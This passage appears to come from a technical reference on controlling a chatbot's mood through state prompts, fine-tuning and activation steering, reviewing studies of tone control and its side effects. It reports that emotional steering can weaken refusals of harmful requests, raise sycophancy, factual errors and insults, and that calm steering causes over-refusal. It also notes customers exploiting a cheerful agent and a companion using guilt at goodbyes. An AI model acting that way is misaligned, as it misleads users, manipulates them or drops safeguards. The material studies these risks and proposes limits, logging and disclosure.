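In the open-ended tasks, the model described its current feelings, made up a personal memory and completed ambiguous situations. GPT-4o labelled the emotion in each text, and accuracy is the share of labels that matched the target. In a multiple-choice task, the model picked its current emotion from a list. In two word tasks, it completed word fragments and recalled words from a mixed list. The researchers measured how far these words were from the target emotion in valence, arousal and dominance. GPT-4o also rated fluency and coherence from 1 to 5. These are the results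 for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | Setting | Open-ended accuracy | Multiple-choice accuracy | Distance of words from target | Fluency | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, instruction only | Medium | 74.6% | 100% | 0.59 | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| | Strong | 77.5% | 100% | 0.58 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Prompt with examples | Medium | 84.6% | 100% | 0.50 | 4.7 | 4.4 |
| | Strong | 87.3% | 100% | 0.51 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
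| Prompt with a description based on examples | Medium | 81.4% | 100% | 0.50 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| | Strong | 84.2% | 100% | 0.50 | 4.7 | 4.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2,048 steps | 73.5% | 46.7% | 0.56 | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| DPO | 128 steps | 57.8% | 34.0% | 0.65 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Steering, two middle layers | β = 3 | 50.3% | 85.7% | 0.58 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| | β = 5 | 74.5% | 98.6% | 0.57 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Steering, all layers | β = 0.55 | 72.7% | 1.7% | 0.58 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
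| | β = 0.80 | 92.4% | 33.8% | 0.56 | 2.4 | 1.7 |

The strongest steering had the highest open-ended accuracy, but its fluency score of 2.4 is too low for a support agent. Banayeeanzade and colleagues treat any fluency score below 4 as a failure of the method. Among the settings that scored at least 4, steering and supervised fine-tuning did about as well as a plain instruction, and prompts with examples did clearly better. The perfect multiple-choice scores for prompts mean little, because the prompt already contains the answer.

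DPO may have scored low because of this setup. Its training data were labelled social-media posts, while supervised fine-tuning used everyday sentences rewritten in an emotional tone. Maiya and colleagues also used DPO in the first stage of their character training, but with replies written for the purpose, and that stage gave the models recognisable characters.

The general pattern was the same for Llama 3.1 70B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B, and human annotators ranked the methods in much the same order as GPT-4o did. But each emotion was fixed throughout, so the comparison tested whether the methods could produce a tone without testing whether they could update it, such as by taking a character from anger back to calm.

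### Control of strength

In PsySET, prompt words such as "slightly" and "intensely" changed how strong the tone seemed. But the stronger prompts raised open-ended accuracy by only about three percentage points and left the word tasks almost unchanged, so Banayeeanzade and colleagues describe prompts as giving partial control. With steering, the emotion grew steadily as β increased. Supervised fine-tuning also gave fairly smooth control through the number of training steps, but a program would need a saved adapter for each strength.

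Prompts with examples had a similar problem with personality. When the researchers asked for extraversion, nearly every answer on one test scored the maximum of 5. Steering a few middle layers matched or beat the best prompt on that test and on a measure of writing style.

Open-ended accuracy counts how many texts have the right emotion, not how strong it is. Human ratings are more direct evidence. Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, collected over 7,000 ratings from 190 people. They steered an uncensored version of Llama 3 8B towards six emotions at strengths from 0 to 0.35, using 19 different prompts. Participants rated each text for all six emotions from 0 to 7, without knowing the target. The average ratings for the target emotion were:

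| Target emotion | No steering | Strongest steering |
|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 |

Five of the six emotions became noticeably stronger, although joy peaked, at 4.63, just below the maximum steering strength. The usable range was smaller than the table suggests, because for most emotions the texts became harder to understand above a strength of about 0.15 to 0.2. Texts steered towards anger also seemed more disgusted and sad, so a support agent steered to sound irritated might also sound disgusted with the customer. Individual raters often disagreed, and only averages over ten people were reliable.

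Yong, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering*, tested a method called EmoVec on eight emotions. GPT-4o scored the target emotion in each reply from 0 to 100, and a separate model measured how close the meaning stayed to the unsteered reply. For Qwen2.5 7B, the averages were:

| Strength | Emotion score | Similarity in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.5 | 1.00 |
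| 5 | 72.5 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 76.2 | 0.89 |
| 50 | 84.2 | 0.80 |

The score rises with each increase in steering strength, but not in proportion. Raising the strength from 5 to 10 adds 3.7 points, while raising it from 10 to 50 adds only 8.0. The score for a single emotion can also fall as strength increases. In Llama 3.1 8B, disgust rose from 51.3 without steering to 61.6 at strength 5, then dropped to 54.2 at strength 10. The published formulas for EmoVec are odd. They subtract the average emotional shift, which most other methods use as the vector, and build the vector from the remaining variation. The code may do something different.

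### Calibrating the strength

Because β has no fixed meaning, a developer has to measure what each value does. In *Persona Dosing*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned this into a general method. They replaced the fixed vector with a small trained network that shifts the activations towards a trait by an amount set with a single number. They measured the average trait score, from 0 to 100, at 13 settings, fitted a rising curve, and used the curve to find the setting for any requested score. Then they checked the result on new questions.

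They requested scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80 for seven traits, including impolite, apathetic and optimistic:

| Model | Requests within the fitted range | Of these, sufficiently coherent | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22 of 28 | 19 | 6.1 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 20 of 28 | 20 | 6.2 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | 14 of 28 | 13 | 4.7 points |

The errors cover only requests that the curve could reach, so Gemma's low error applies to the narrowest range of requests. For sycophancy in Qwen, the four requests produced average scores of 12.9, 37.1, 56.3 and 80.5, a gain of about 1.1 between the lowest and highest requests. Kim and Khalid's model, which they had trained to follow valence targets in the prompt, had a gain of 0.26. The contrast is large, although the traits and scales differ and sycophancy in Qwen is one of the cases that worked well.

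The system must be recalibrated whenever it changes. After the steering network was trained further, the setting needed for a sycophancy score of 60 dropped from 1.49 to 0.87. The requested score is also a target for the average across replies, and a single reply can miss it by much more than the average does.

A developer could calibrate a state prompt in the same way, within the range of tones that the prompt can produce.

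### The cost of strong steering

Steering can make a model's replies drift off topic, which would be worse than a bland tone. Dong and colleagues scored how well replies stayed on topic, from 0 to 1. For Llama 3.1, the score fell from 0.93 to 0.61 with a general emotion vector and to 0.32 when they doubled the vector. Qwen2.5's score barely changed at normal strength (0.99 to 0.98) but fell to 0.60 at double strength.

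*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) compared activation steering with prompting on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. As steering strength increased, the trait usually became more visible, peaked and then faded as the text became incoherent. Average coherence was 49.3 out of 100 with steering and about 88 with prompting. The steering average seems to include settings that were far too strong, so a well-tuned steering system should be more coherent.

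The results also depended on what the researchers wanted to change:

| Behaviour | Prompt | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 87.9 | 90.8 |
| Character types, such as a pirate | 88.7 | 67.1 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 89.1 | 51.4 |

A steering vector can apparently make a model more outgoing, but it can't easily give the model Marie Curie's biography. For a support agent called Sam, this suggests using steering for mood and keeping the persona prompt for Sam's job, knowledge and vocabulary.

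### How long the effects last

Fine-tuning seems well suited to a lasting character, because the tone doesn't depend on a prompt that gets further back as the conversation grows. Merrill and Srivastava (2025), in *Point of Order*, tested this in simulated court hearings, school-board meetings and council sessions. Models played real participants, either from a detailed prompt alone or after fine-tuning on transcripts. A classifier was used to identify the speaker of each contribution, and the table shows how its accuracy changed from the first tenth of a meeting to the last. Some versions also labelled each contribution with its purpose, such as proposing a motion.

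| Model | Prompt only | Fine-tuned | Prompt only, with labels | Fine-tuned, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | −0.18 | −0.05 | −0.14 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.04 | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | −0.10 | 0.10 | −0.12 | 0.08 |
| Average size of change | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

Fine-tuning stopped the decline in Qwen and nearly stopped it in GPT-OSS, but Llama declined slightly more after training. The estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of up to 0.16. A second measure was whether a classifier accepted each contribution as plausible for its speaker. On average, fine-tuned models changed at least as much on this measure as prompted ones.

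The simulation also kept only the latest 1,024 tokens of each meeting, so a growing transcript couldn't dilute the persona prompt. Such dilution is one suspected cause of drift in ordinary chats. A model can also be identifiable as a particular judge without staying irritated.

Maiya and colleagues tested whether their trained characters stayed in character when told to stop role-playing. Characters created with a system prompt often reverted to the usual helpful assistant. Steered characters held up much better in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen, and the trained characters were the most robust on average. The test is relevant to a game character whose players try to make it drop its role, but it doesn't measure gradual drift.

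Their only multi-turn test had two turns. The original model wrote the first reply, and the trained model then responded to "Tell me more." A classifier recognised the trained character with an F1 score of 0.95 for Llama, 0.86 for Qwen and 0.95 for Gemma. With DPO alone, the scores were 0.79, 0.66 and 0.84, so the later training on self-written text helped the models ignore an out-of-character reply. The researchers did not include a system prompt in this comparison.

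Training doesn't fully prevent drift. Models learn their ordinary assistant manner in training, yet it weakened in the therapy-like conversations in *The Assistant Axis*. Ding and colleagues tested 23 models from ten organisations and found that it also drifted in some of them during long programming sessions. Replacing the old transcript with a summary did not reliably restore it.

The effect of steering might last longer than that of a prompt, since the program adds the vector again for every token. But curt or cheerful replies from earlier turns remain in the transcript and still affect the activations. Diallo and colleagues, Yong and colleagues, and Jin and colleagues tested only single replies. To find out whether the effect lasts, a developer would need to hold β constant for twenty turns of a neutral script and measure the tone, the same test a fixed state prompt needs.

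A mood has to persist, but it also has to change in response to events. A model trained to be curt will still be curt after the customer apologises. To change its tone, the program has to switch adapters, as Aura does, or override the training with a prompt.

### Letting the state set the steering strength

An external affect state doesn't have to reach the model as text. The estimator and update rule can stay the same, while the program converts the stored valence into a steering strength:

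```
state = update(state, estimate)
beta  = calibration(state.valence)
reply = model(history + message, add = beta * v / norm(v))
```

Suppose v points from unpleasant to pleasant text. In a made-up calibration, replies have an average valence of 0.30 at β = 0, −0.10 at β = −3 and −0.45 at β = −6. The program can read the required strength off straight lines between these points. For the refund conversation at the start of this reference, this gives:

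| Latest message | Stored valence | β |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.00 | −2.3 |
| Angry complaint | −0.15 | −3.4 |
| Second angry complaint | −0.26 | −4.4 |
| Thanks | −0.06 | −2.7 |

Even the neutral mood needs a negative β, because this model's default tone is slightly cheerful. The steering strength follows small changes in the state, whereas a prompt with wording bands would change only when the state crossed from one band to another. The prompt also contains no emotion word for the model to announce, and old state prompts don't accumulate in the history.

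Something similar can still happen inside the model, because programs often save the results of processing earlier turns to avoid repeating the work. If the program steered the model during those turns, the saved results reflect the old mood. The program would then have to reprocess the history at the new steering strength or accept some delay in the change of mood.

Stronger control also strengthens the feedback loop. If calibration brings the gain to 1 and the estimator weights the user's message and the reply equally, smoothing with α = 0.3 has a half-life of 4.3 turns, compared with 2.3 at a gain of 0.26. Scoring only the user's messages avoids this slowdown.

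EmoVec contains the closest existing component, a small network that Yong and colleagues trained to choose the steering strength from the context. On 500 counselling questions, it raised the score for emotional richness from 66.1 to 78.8 in Qwen2.5 7B and from 58.3 to 69.7 in Llama 3.1 8B, while the completeness of the answers barely changed. These gains are over unsteered replies, so a well-chosen constant strength might have done as well. The network also stores nothing between turns. Replacing it with an update rule could carry the strength over from one turn to the next.

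Arousal and dominance would need their own vectors, and vectors added together can interfere with one another. A sensible first version would use a vector for valence alone, limit β to the range where replies remain fluent, and control the other two scales through the prompt.

A state prompt and a steering vector can also control the same aspect of tone together. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, used both to control the sentiment of summaries. In Gemma 3 12B, a prompt plus a steering strength of 0.5 shifted sentiment about as much as steering alone at 1.5. Adding a prompt therefore allows weaker steering for a similar shift, which reduces the risk of the repetition and invented facts found at high strengths. Steering alone worked better than prompting in the smallest models tested, but the two were about equal in larger ones, so the benefit of adding a vector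 may depend on the model's size.

### Training a model to follow state prompts

Fine-tuning can also teach a model to respond more strongly to a changing state. The training examples would contain the same message with different state prompts and a suitable reply for each. With DPO, a developer can use the same two replies twice and swap the preference:

| State prompt | Chosen reply | Rejected reply |
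|---|---|---|
| Valence −0.5 | "It's late. I'm checking why." | "Happy to look into that for you!" |
| Valence 0.5 | "Happy to look into that for you!" | "It's late. I'm checking why." |

To fit both rows, a model has to use the number rather than become more curt in general. Some examples should also include a transcript that conflicts with the state, such as a friendly conversation with a valence of −0.5, so that the model doesn't learn to copy the transcript's tone instead.

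Kim and Khalid's low gain shows that training on targets isn't enough by itself. A model that rarely produces strong emotion has few strong examples to learn from, but steering could help to supply them. A developer could generate replies at several values of β, discard the incoherent ones, score the rest and write each score into the matching state prompt. A model fine-tuned on these examples would need only the prompt, so the program could run it without access to the activations.

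Some evidence suggests that a model can learn to use short labels. Fine-tuned models predicted the speakers' real words better when Merrill and Srivastava included each contribution's purpose in the training text. But a label such as "propose motion" also reveals part of the content, which makes prediction easier regardless of tone. A test for affect would have to measure whether the gain rises on new messages and whether the model still follows the state twenty turns later.

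### Choosing a method

A developer who uses a closed model through a chat service usually has to rely on a state prompt. With an open-weight model, a prompt with example replies is still worth trying first, because it did best in PsySET among the methods that kept the text fluent. Steering is worth considering when the mood needs finer gradations than the prompt can produce, and fine-tuning when the character's usual manner should stay the same for months. PsySET's separate tests and studies of warmth training found that all three methods can also affect accuracy and safety.

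| | State prompt | Fine-tuning | Activation steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Any chat model | Weights, or a provider's training service | Activations, usually in an open-weight model |
| Strength control | Partial, and replies are often too mild | Set by data and training steps | Smooth within a limited range, after calibration |
| Persistence | Can fade, but the program can renew it every turn | Stays in the weights, though behaviour can still drift | Acts on every token, but long conversations are largely untested |
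| Speed of change | Every reply | New training or a switch of adapter | Every reply, or even within one |
| Cost | A few extra tokens per turn | Training data and GPU time, then little per reply | Example texts, calibration and hosting the model |
| Inspectability | Anyone can read the instruction | Visible only through tests of behaviour | β is easy to log, but the vector's effect needs testing |

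## Side effects on accuracy, safety and decisions

A state prompt is meant to change only a model's tone, but it may also change the facts the model states, the requests it refuses or the choices it makes. Suppose a customer thanks a shop's agent for refunding a delivery fee, but the shop doesn't refund delivery fees. The agent should say so whether its mood makes it pleasant or curt. Most of the evidence on these side effects comes from studies that set the emotion through training or activations, so a state prompt may have weaker or different effects.

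### Warmth and factual errors

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o. They used 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in which GPT-4o had rewritten every answer to sound warmer while keeping its content. They tested the fine-tuned models on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

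The original models got 4–35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. Training for warmth added an average of 7.4 percentage points, and the gap depended on what else the user wrote:

| User's message | Extra errors in warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Question only | 7.4 |
| Question with an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| Question with admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
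| Question with a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| Question with a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In one example, a user who feels down says that the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and agrees. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above the average for plain questions. Ordinary tests would probably have missed the problem, because the warm models did about as well as the originals in mathematics and broad knowledge and refused plainly harmful requests about as often. The one exception was the smallest model, which dropped 8.6 points in knowledge.

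To check whether any fine-tuning would raise error rates, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with cold, concise answers. The changes in error rates ranged from a 13-point drop to a 3-point rise, so the warm style seemed to be responsible for the warm models' extra errors.

They also gave these three models the warmth instructions in a system prompt, which is closer to a state prompt. The effects were smaller and varied more between models and tasks. But when users stated a wrong belief, accuracy still fell by up to 14 points in Qwen 32B and 12 points in Llama 70B.

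Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute that warmth causes the loss of accuracy. They trained three models on 15,870 ChatGPT conversations, once with the original answers and once with warm rewrites. Averaged over the three models, training on the original answers lowered scores by 7 points on a general-knowledge test, 7 on a test of common falsehoods and 5 on medical questions. Training on the warm rewrites lowered them by 7, 6 and 5, so warmth did not add to the loss on these tests.

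This comparison is also imperfect, because the original and rewritten answers may differ in quality as well as tone. Shi and colleagues' second experiment suggests that warmth may still have some effect. They trained the models on 4,803 examples that matched the tests more closely, either with warm answers throughout or with a tone chosen for each kind of task. In a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, uniform warmth lowered scores by 9 to 23 points, while the chosen tones changed scores by −8, +20 and −6 points. Using warmth everywhere therefore seems riskier than using it where it suits the task.

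Shi and colleagues' prompt tests are the most relevant to an affect state. GPT-4o mini's score on school mathematics fell from 91.5% to 84.6% as system prompts became warmer. Its general-knowledge score fell from 73.2% to 62.0% with the warmth instructions from Ibrahim and colleagues' study. The same instructions raised Llama 3.1 8B's mathematics score from 39.0% to 64.6% but halved its medical reasoning score, from 43.4% to 21.7%. Shi and colleagues suggest that the longer prompt happened to help Llama reason. A prompt that limited warmth to emotional content kept GPT-4o mini's mathematics score within 1.1 points of its score with the neutral prompt.

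A reply can be warm without having high valence, as when it offers sympathy to a grieving user. These results therefore apply most directly to a companion or support agent whose state prompt asks for kindness. A character whose state prompt asks only for high valence might behave differently.

### Refusals, false premises and insults

Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested what else changes when a model sounds joyful or angry. They put Llama 3.1 8B through TrustLLM, a collection of tests for truthfulness, safety, fairness and privacy. They set the emotion mainly through activations, but report that two of the effects also appeared with prompts:

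| Behaviour | Joy | Anger | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | Much weaker | Weaker | Activations, and prompts for joy |
| Correcting a false premise | Weaker | Weaker | Activations |
| Avoiding toxic language | Better | Worse | Activations |
| Protecting private information | Worse | Slightly better | Activations |
| Avoiding stereotypes and bias | Worse | Little change | Activations, with results that varied by method |
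| Explicit moral judgements | Worse | Worse | Activations and prompts |

One question was based on the false premise that Apple had developed the first smartphone. Without steering, the model corrected this and named the IBM Simon. The joyful model answered excitedly and invented a "Motorola DynaMichie". When given a false claim about who had created Google, the angry model rejected it, but made up the name of one founder and called the other an idiot. The customer with the delivery fee could also get made-up facts or insults.

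Joy's effect on refusals matters most for a state fed back through the prompt, because it also appeared with prompts. Designers who worry about an angry agent may not limit how cheerful it can get. Anger improved privacy, but this is less useful than it looks. Banayeeanzade and colleagues suggest that the angry model gave shorter replies and refused more often, and an agent that refuses more often will also turn away customers who ask for their own order details.

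Some of the losses may be scoring errors, because other language models graded several of the tests and had trouble with very emotional text. In one case, the joyful model tried to correct a stereotype about crime in Berlin but wrote so much about joy after the fall of the Wall that the grader marked it wrong. The toxicity test used only replies to harmful requests that the model had failed to refuse, so it doesn't measure how often an angry agent would insult an ordinary customer.

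Joy and anger differ in both valence and arousal, so these tests can't separate the two scales. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, found directions in the models' activations that corresponded to valence and arousal, then used them to change each scale separately. Emotions plotted along these directions formed a rough circle, as in Russell's model. Sun and colleagues note that researchers at Anthropic independently found a similar arrangement in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

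Arousal had the clearer effects on behaviour. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. Harmful requests came from a safety test called HarmBench, and the second row shows how often the model's answer to a political question matched the opinion the user had stated:

| Behaviour | Arousal lowered (−0.30) | No steering | Arousal raised (+0.30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful requests | 93.5% | 86.5% | 59.5% |
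| Matched the user's political opinion | 61% | 78% | 84% |

A more excited model was therefore more compliant in both senses. Steering in random directions hardly changed either behaviour. The calmer model also refused more harmless requests, so it wasn't simply safer. At the strongest setting, refusals on XSTest, a test for exaggerated caution, rose from 8% to 86%, although 29–71% of replies steered that strongly along the arousal scale were abnormal text. Qwen3 14B changed in the same direction, but less. It refused 95.5% of harmful requests at the calm extreme and 67.0% at the excited one, and produced almost no abnormal text.

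Sun and colleagues explain this through vocabulary. About 83% of Llama's refusals began with "I", usually as part of "I can't", while compliant answers often began with words such as "Here". The refusal words lie towards the unpleasant, calm side of the model's emotion space, so raising arousal makes them less likely, and a reply that begins with "Here" will probably go on to comply. In a further experiment, interfering with typical refusal and compliance words changed refusal rates sharply, while interfering with random words in the same way did not.

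If this explanation is right, tone and content can't be fully separated, because the first word of a reply carries both. The study also offers some evidence from prompts, where negative emotional phrases placed before a request shifted the activations in the unpleasant, calm direction. The phrase that shifted them most increased refusals by 30%.

The study *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* found a similar pattern with E-STEER, which also sets valence, arousal and dominance through activations. In Qwen3 8B, lowering valence to −3 on a scale from −10 to 10 reduced the probability of unsafe output by 52.7% relative to neutral, and lowering arousal to −3 reduced it by 21.7%. High dominance also reduced it, but partly because the model gave more generic refusals. But in gpt-oss-20b, very excited or confident settings could weaken the safeguards, so a more dominant character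 isn't necessarily safer.

### Task success and an agent's decisions

E-STEER also changed how well models solved problems. They usually did best at moderate settings and worst at extreme ones. In one test of logical reasoning, Qwen3 8B got 57.5% right at neutral valence and 60.7% at +3. Performance varied much less when the researchers steered randomly chosen features instead of the emotional ones, so the effect didn't come just from disturbing the model.

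The study then built an agent from three components that plan, decide and carry out steps, and gave it research and general-assistant tasks. These were the best settings for overall success:

| Scale | Best setting | Gain over neutral | Difference between best and worst, relative to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | −3 | 16.0% | 145% |
| Arousal | +3 | 16.7% | 58% |
| Dominance | +3 | 28.0% | 146% |

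The gains appear to be relative, so a rise from 25% to 32% would count as a 28% gain. Choosing the best of several settings after the test also makes the gains look larger than they would be on new tasks. The large differences between settings are harder to dismiss. The decision component was sensitive to emotion, for example in how often it sent a plan back for revision, while the tool-using component was affected least.

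*How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* concludes that emotional biases accumulate over an agent's steps, but its experiments measured each component and the final result, not how the bias grew from step to step. The conclusion is plausible because small losses multiply. If an emotion lowers the chance of getting each step right from 98% to 95%, the chance of completing a 20-step task falls from 67% to 36%. A direct test would compare similar tasks with different numbers of steps, or apply the emotion only to the first few steps.

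These results may not carry over to prompts, which gave somewhat weaker control than E-STEER in the study's comparison. Prompts came close to E-STEER on valence, but had lower correlations between requested and measured affect for arousal (0.90 versus 0.98) and dominance (0.78 versus 0.92).

In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) set the emotion through a prompt. Each model first described an imagined scene that would cause happiness, sadness, anger or anxiety, without naming the emotion. This description stayed in the conversation as the model's own statement. The model then played the Iowa Gambling Task, choosing 100 times from four decks of cards. Two decks pay $100 a card but lose money over time because of large penalties. The other two pay only $50 a card but are better in the long run.

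On average, emotion had no significant effect on the choices of the four models in the main test, although mood affects how quickly people learn the game. Anger did affect some agents. When angry, a simple agent based on Qwen2.5 7B settled on a deck about 11 rounds earlier (p = 0.0003), but the same kind of agent based on gpt-oss-20b settled later. With a more elaborate agent that wrote notes to itself, angry gpt-oss-20b was less likely to recover after a bad first 20 rounds. These effects did not consistently worsen results.

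This is mildly reassuring for state prompts, but a single scene is a weak version of an affect state. The scene moved further back in the context as the game went on, whereas a program would put the mood next to every decision. Ho and colleagues also kept the emotional context the same whatever happened in the game. An affect state could make an agent angrier after each loss, when it should reconsider its strategy.

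### A mood that changes during the conversation

None of the tests so far in this section used a state that the program updated from turn to turn. A developer can test a fixed persona once with its final instructions, but an affect state may produce different instructions at turn 12 than at turn 1, depending partly on what the user has written.

An agent's highest error rate in any mood that users can produce matters more than its average rate. Suppose an agent wrongly approves 2% of doubtful refunds in a neutral mood and 8% when it is very pleased. A test in the neutral mood would miss the higher rate. If the agent is very pleased on a tenth of turns and neutral otherwise, the overall rate is 2.6%, which still looks harmless. But a customer who is always cheerful may keep the agent very pleased and its error rate at 8%, and a customer who has noticed the pattern can be cheerful on purpose.

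Users' emotions can also affect the reply directly. In *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity in Shaping Large Language Model Behavior* (2026), adding joy or encouragement to a request made models more agreeable than adding anger or insecurity did. In a system with an affect state, a cheerful message would have this effect and also raise the valence in the next state prompt. If the update rule makes a companion gentler when the user is sad, it adds warmth in the situation where Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models made the most extra errors.

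Agreement can also create a feedback loop. The agent gives in, the customer thanks it, and the thanks improve its mood, which makes it more likely to give in again. Scoring only the user's messages prevents the runaway feedback caused by scoring the agent's replies, but it doesn't break this loop because the customer's thanks are still scored.

A developer can begin by fixing the state at each value it can take and running the same accuracy and safety tests. With raw numbers there are too many values to try. The wording bands from the section on state prompts make the task finite, because each scale has seven possible descriptions: three strengths on either side of neutral, and no mention at all. With 200 test questions, the number of replies would be:

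| State prompt | Possible descriptions | Replies to check |
|---|---|---|
| Three scales, all strengths | 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 | 68,600 |
| Three scales, without "very" | 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 | 25,000 |
| Valence only, without "very" | 5 | 1,000 |

This is a good reason to store fewer scales than the theory offers, especially since models and estimators handle dominance poorly anyway.

Single questions can't show how an agent behaves after a customer has pressed it for several turns. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 500 scenarios in which a simulated user sends five messages and adapts to each reply. In one example, a team lead wants the model to agree that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. The model should change its view if the team lead produces a confession, but not if the team lead merely insists.

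Pulipaka and colleagues used a language model to score each conversation separately for sycophancy and for how well the replies acknowledged the user's feelings. With a single score, a cold agent that never gives in could pass. The eight widely used models they tested tended to give in under sustained pressure, or to become cold and dismissive when told to put accuracy first. The study did not test affect states, but a developer could run the same scenarios with the state active and with it held at neutral.

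Five messages may be too few to move a slow-changing state far. With a smoothing factor of 0.3, five messages with a valence of 0.8 raise a neutral state to 0.67, enough for "very pleased". With a factor of 0.1, they raise it only to 0.33. The developer would then need longer conversations, or could start some from a state that an earlier chat might have left.

### Limits on the state

The simplest safeguard is to limit the range of moods. Banayeeanzade and colleagues recommend capping intensity, keeping default settings low and running new safety tests after every change to the steering. For a support agent, the limits should cover both negative and positive moods, since anger can make replies toxic and joy can weaken refusals. The tests at fixed states can help set these limits. They should also cover social rules, because Fu and colleagues' emotional agents sometimes followed them less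 well.

A program can limit either the stored state or only the value it writes into the prompt. Suppose a quarrel would take the valence to −0.90, the limit is −0.40, and the customer then sends neutral messages. With a smoothing factor of 0.3, the prompt would contain these values:

| Neutral messages so far | Limit on the stored state | Limit on the prompt only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
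| 1 | −0.28 | −0.40 |
| 2 | −0.20 | −0.40 |
| 3 | −0.14 | −0.31 |
| 4 | −0.10 | −0.22 |
| 7 | −0.03 | −0.07 |

Limiting the stored state makes a character recover from a bad quarrel as quickly as from a mild one. If the limit applies only to the prompt, the character stays cool for longer after the bad quarrel but sounds no colder. A game designer may prefer this longer recovery, but a support agent should probably recover quickly.

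Limits reduce the side effects but don't remove the state's influence on decisions. For that, the program can let the model decide without a state prompt and add the mood afterwards:

```
decision = model(history + message + instruction_to_decide)
reply    = model(decision + state_prompt(state))
```

In the first step, the model might decide, "Refund the item, not the delivery fee. It arrives on Friday." The second step rewrites this as a cheerful or curt reply. Any action, such as issuing the refund, should be based on the decision rather than the wording of the reply. The mood can still have some influence, because earlier emotional replies remain in the history and the second step could make the correction less clear. The extra call also takes time, so the program might use it only for refusals, payments and factual claims.

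Ibrahim and colleagues' training data give some reason to think a model can make an existing answer warmer without making it less accurate. The researchers told GPT-4o to preserve each answer's meaning and accuracy when rewriting it, and they compared 50 rewritten messages with the originals. But models trained on the rewritten answers made more mistakes. Apparently a model can still do worse when it has to find the answer and be warm at the same time.

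### Logging and disclosure

If an agent makes a strange promise, the transcript alone won't show whether its mood contributed. The program should record the estimate, the stored state, the exact state prompt and any action for each turn:

```
turn 12 | estimate 0.80 | state 0.67 | "very pleased" | refunded delivery fee
```

The developer can then regenerate the same turn repeatedly with the recorded mood and with a neutral one. If the agent refunds the fee in 9 of 20 attempts with the recorded mood and 2 of 20 with the neutral one, the mood probably contributed. If the rates are the same, the mood may still have contributed indirectly through the agent's earlier replies. The log also contains guesses about a customer's emotions, so the company should protect it like other personal data and delete it when it is no longer needed.

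Banayeeanzade and colleagues also call for telling users when emotional steering is active, getting their consent when it is used to persuade, and restricting it where users are vulnerable. They point out that stressed or lonely people may be more easily influenced, and a companion app is likely to attract such people. A short notice could say, "This character's mood changes with your conversation." When a user asks why the character seems annoyed, the program can let the model explain what raised or lowered the stored mood.

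Telling users that a program calculates the mood isn't enough if the mood itself puts pressure on them. For example, a companion chatbot could lower its stored valence whenever its user says goodbye, and then sound hurt. The user may still feel guilty about leaving, even knowing that the mood is calculated. The designer can avoid this by excluding goodbyes from the update rule.
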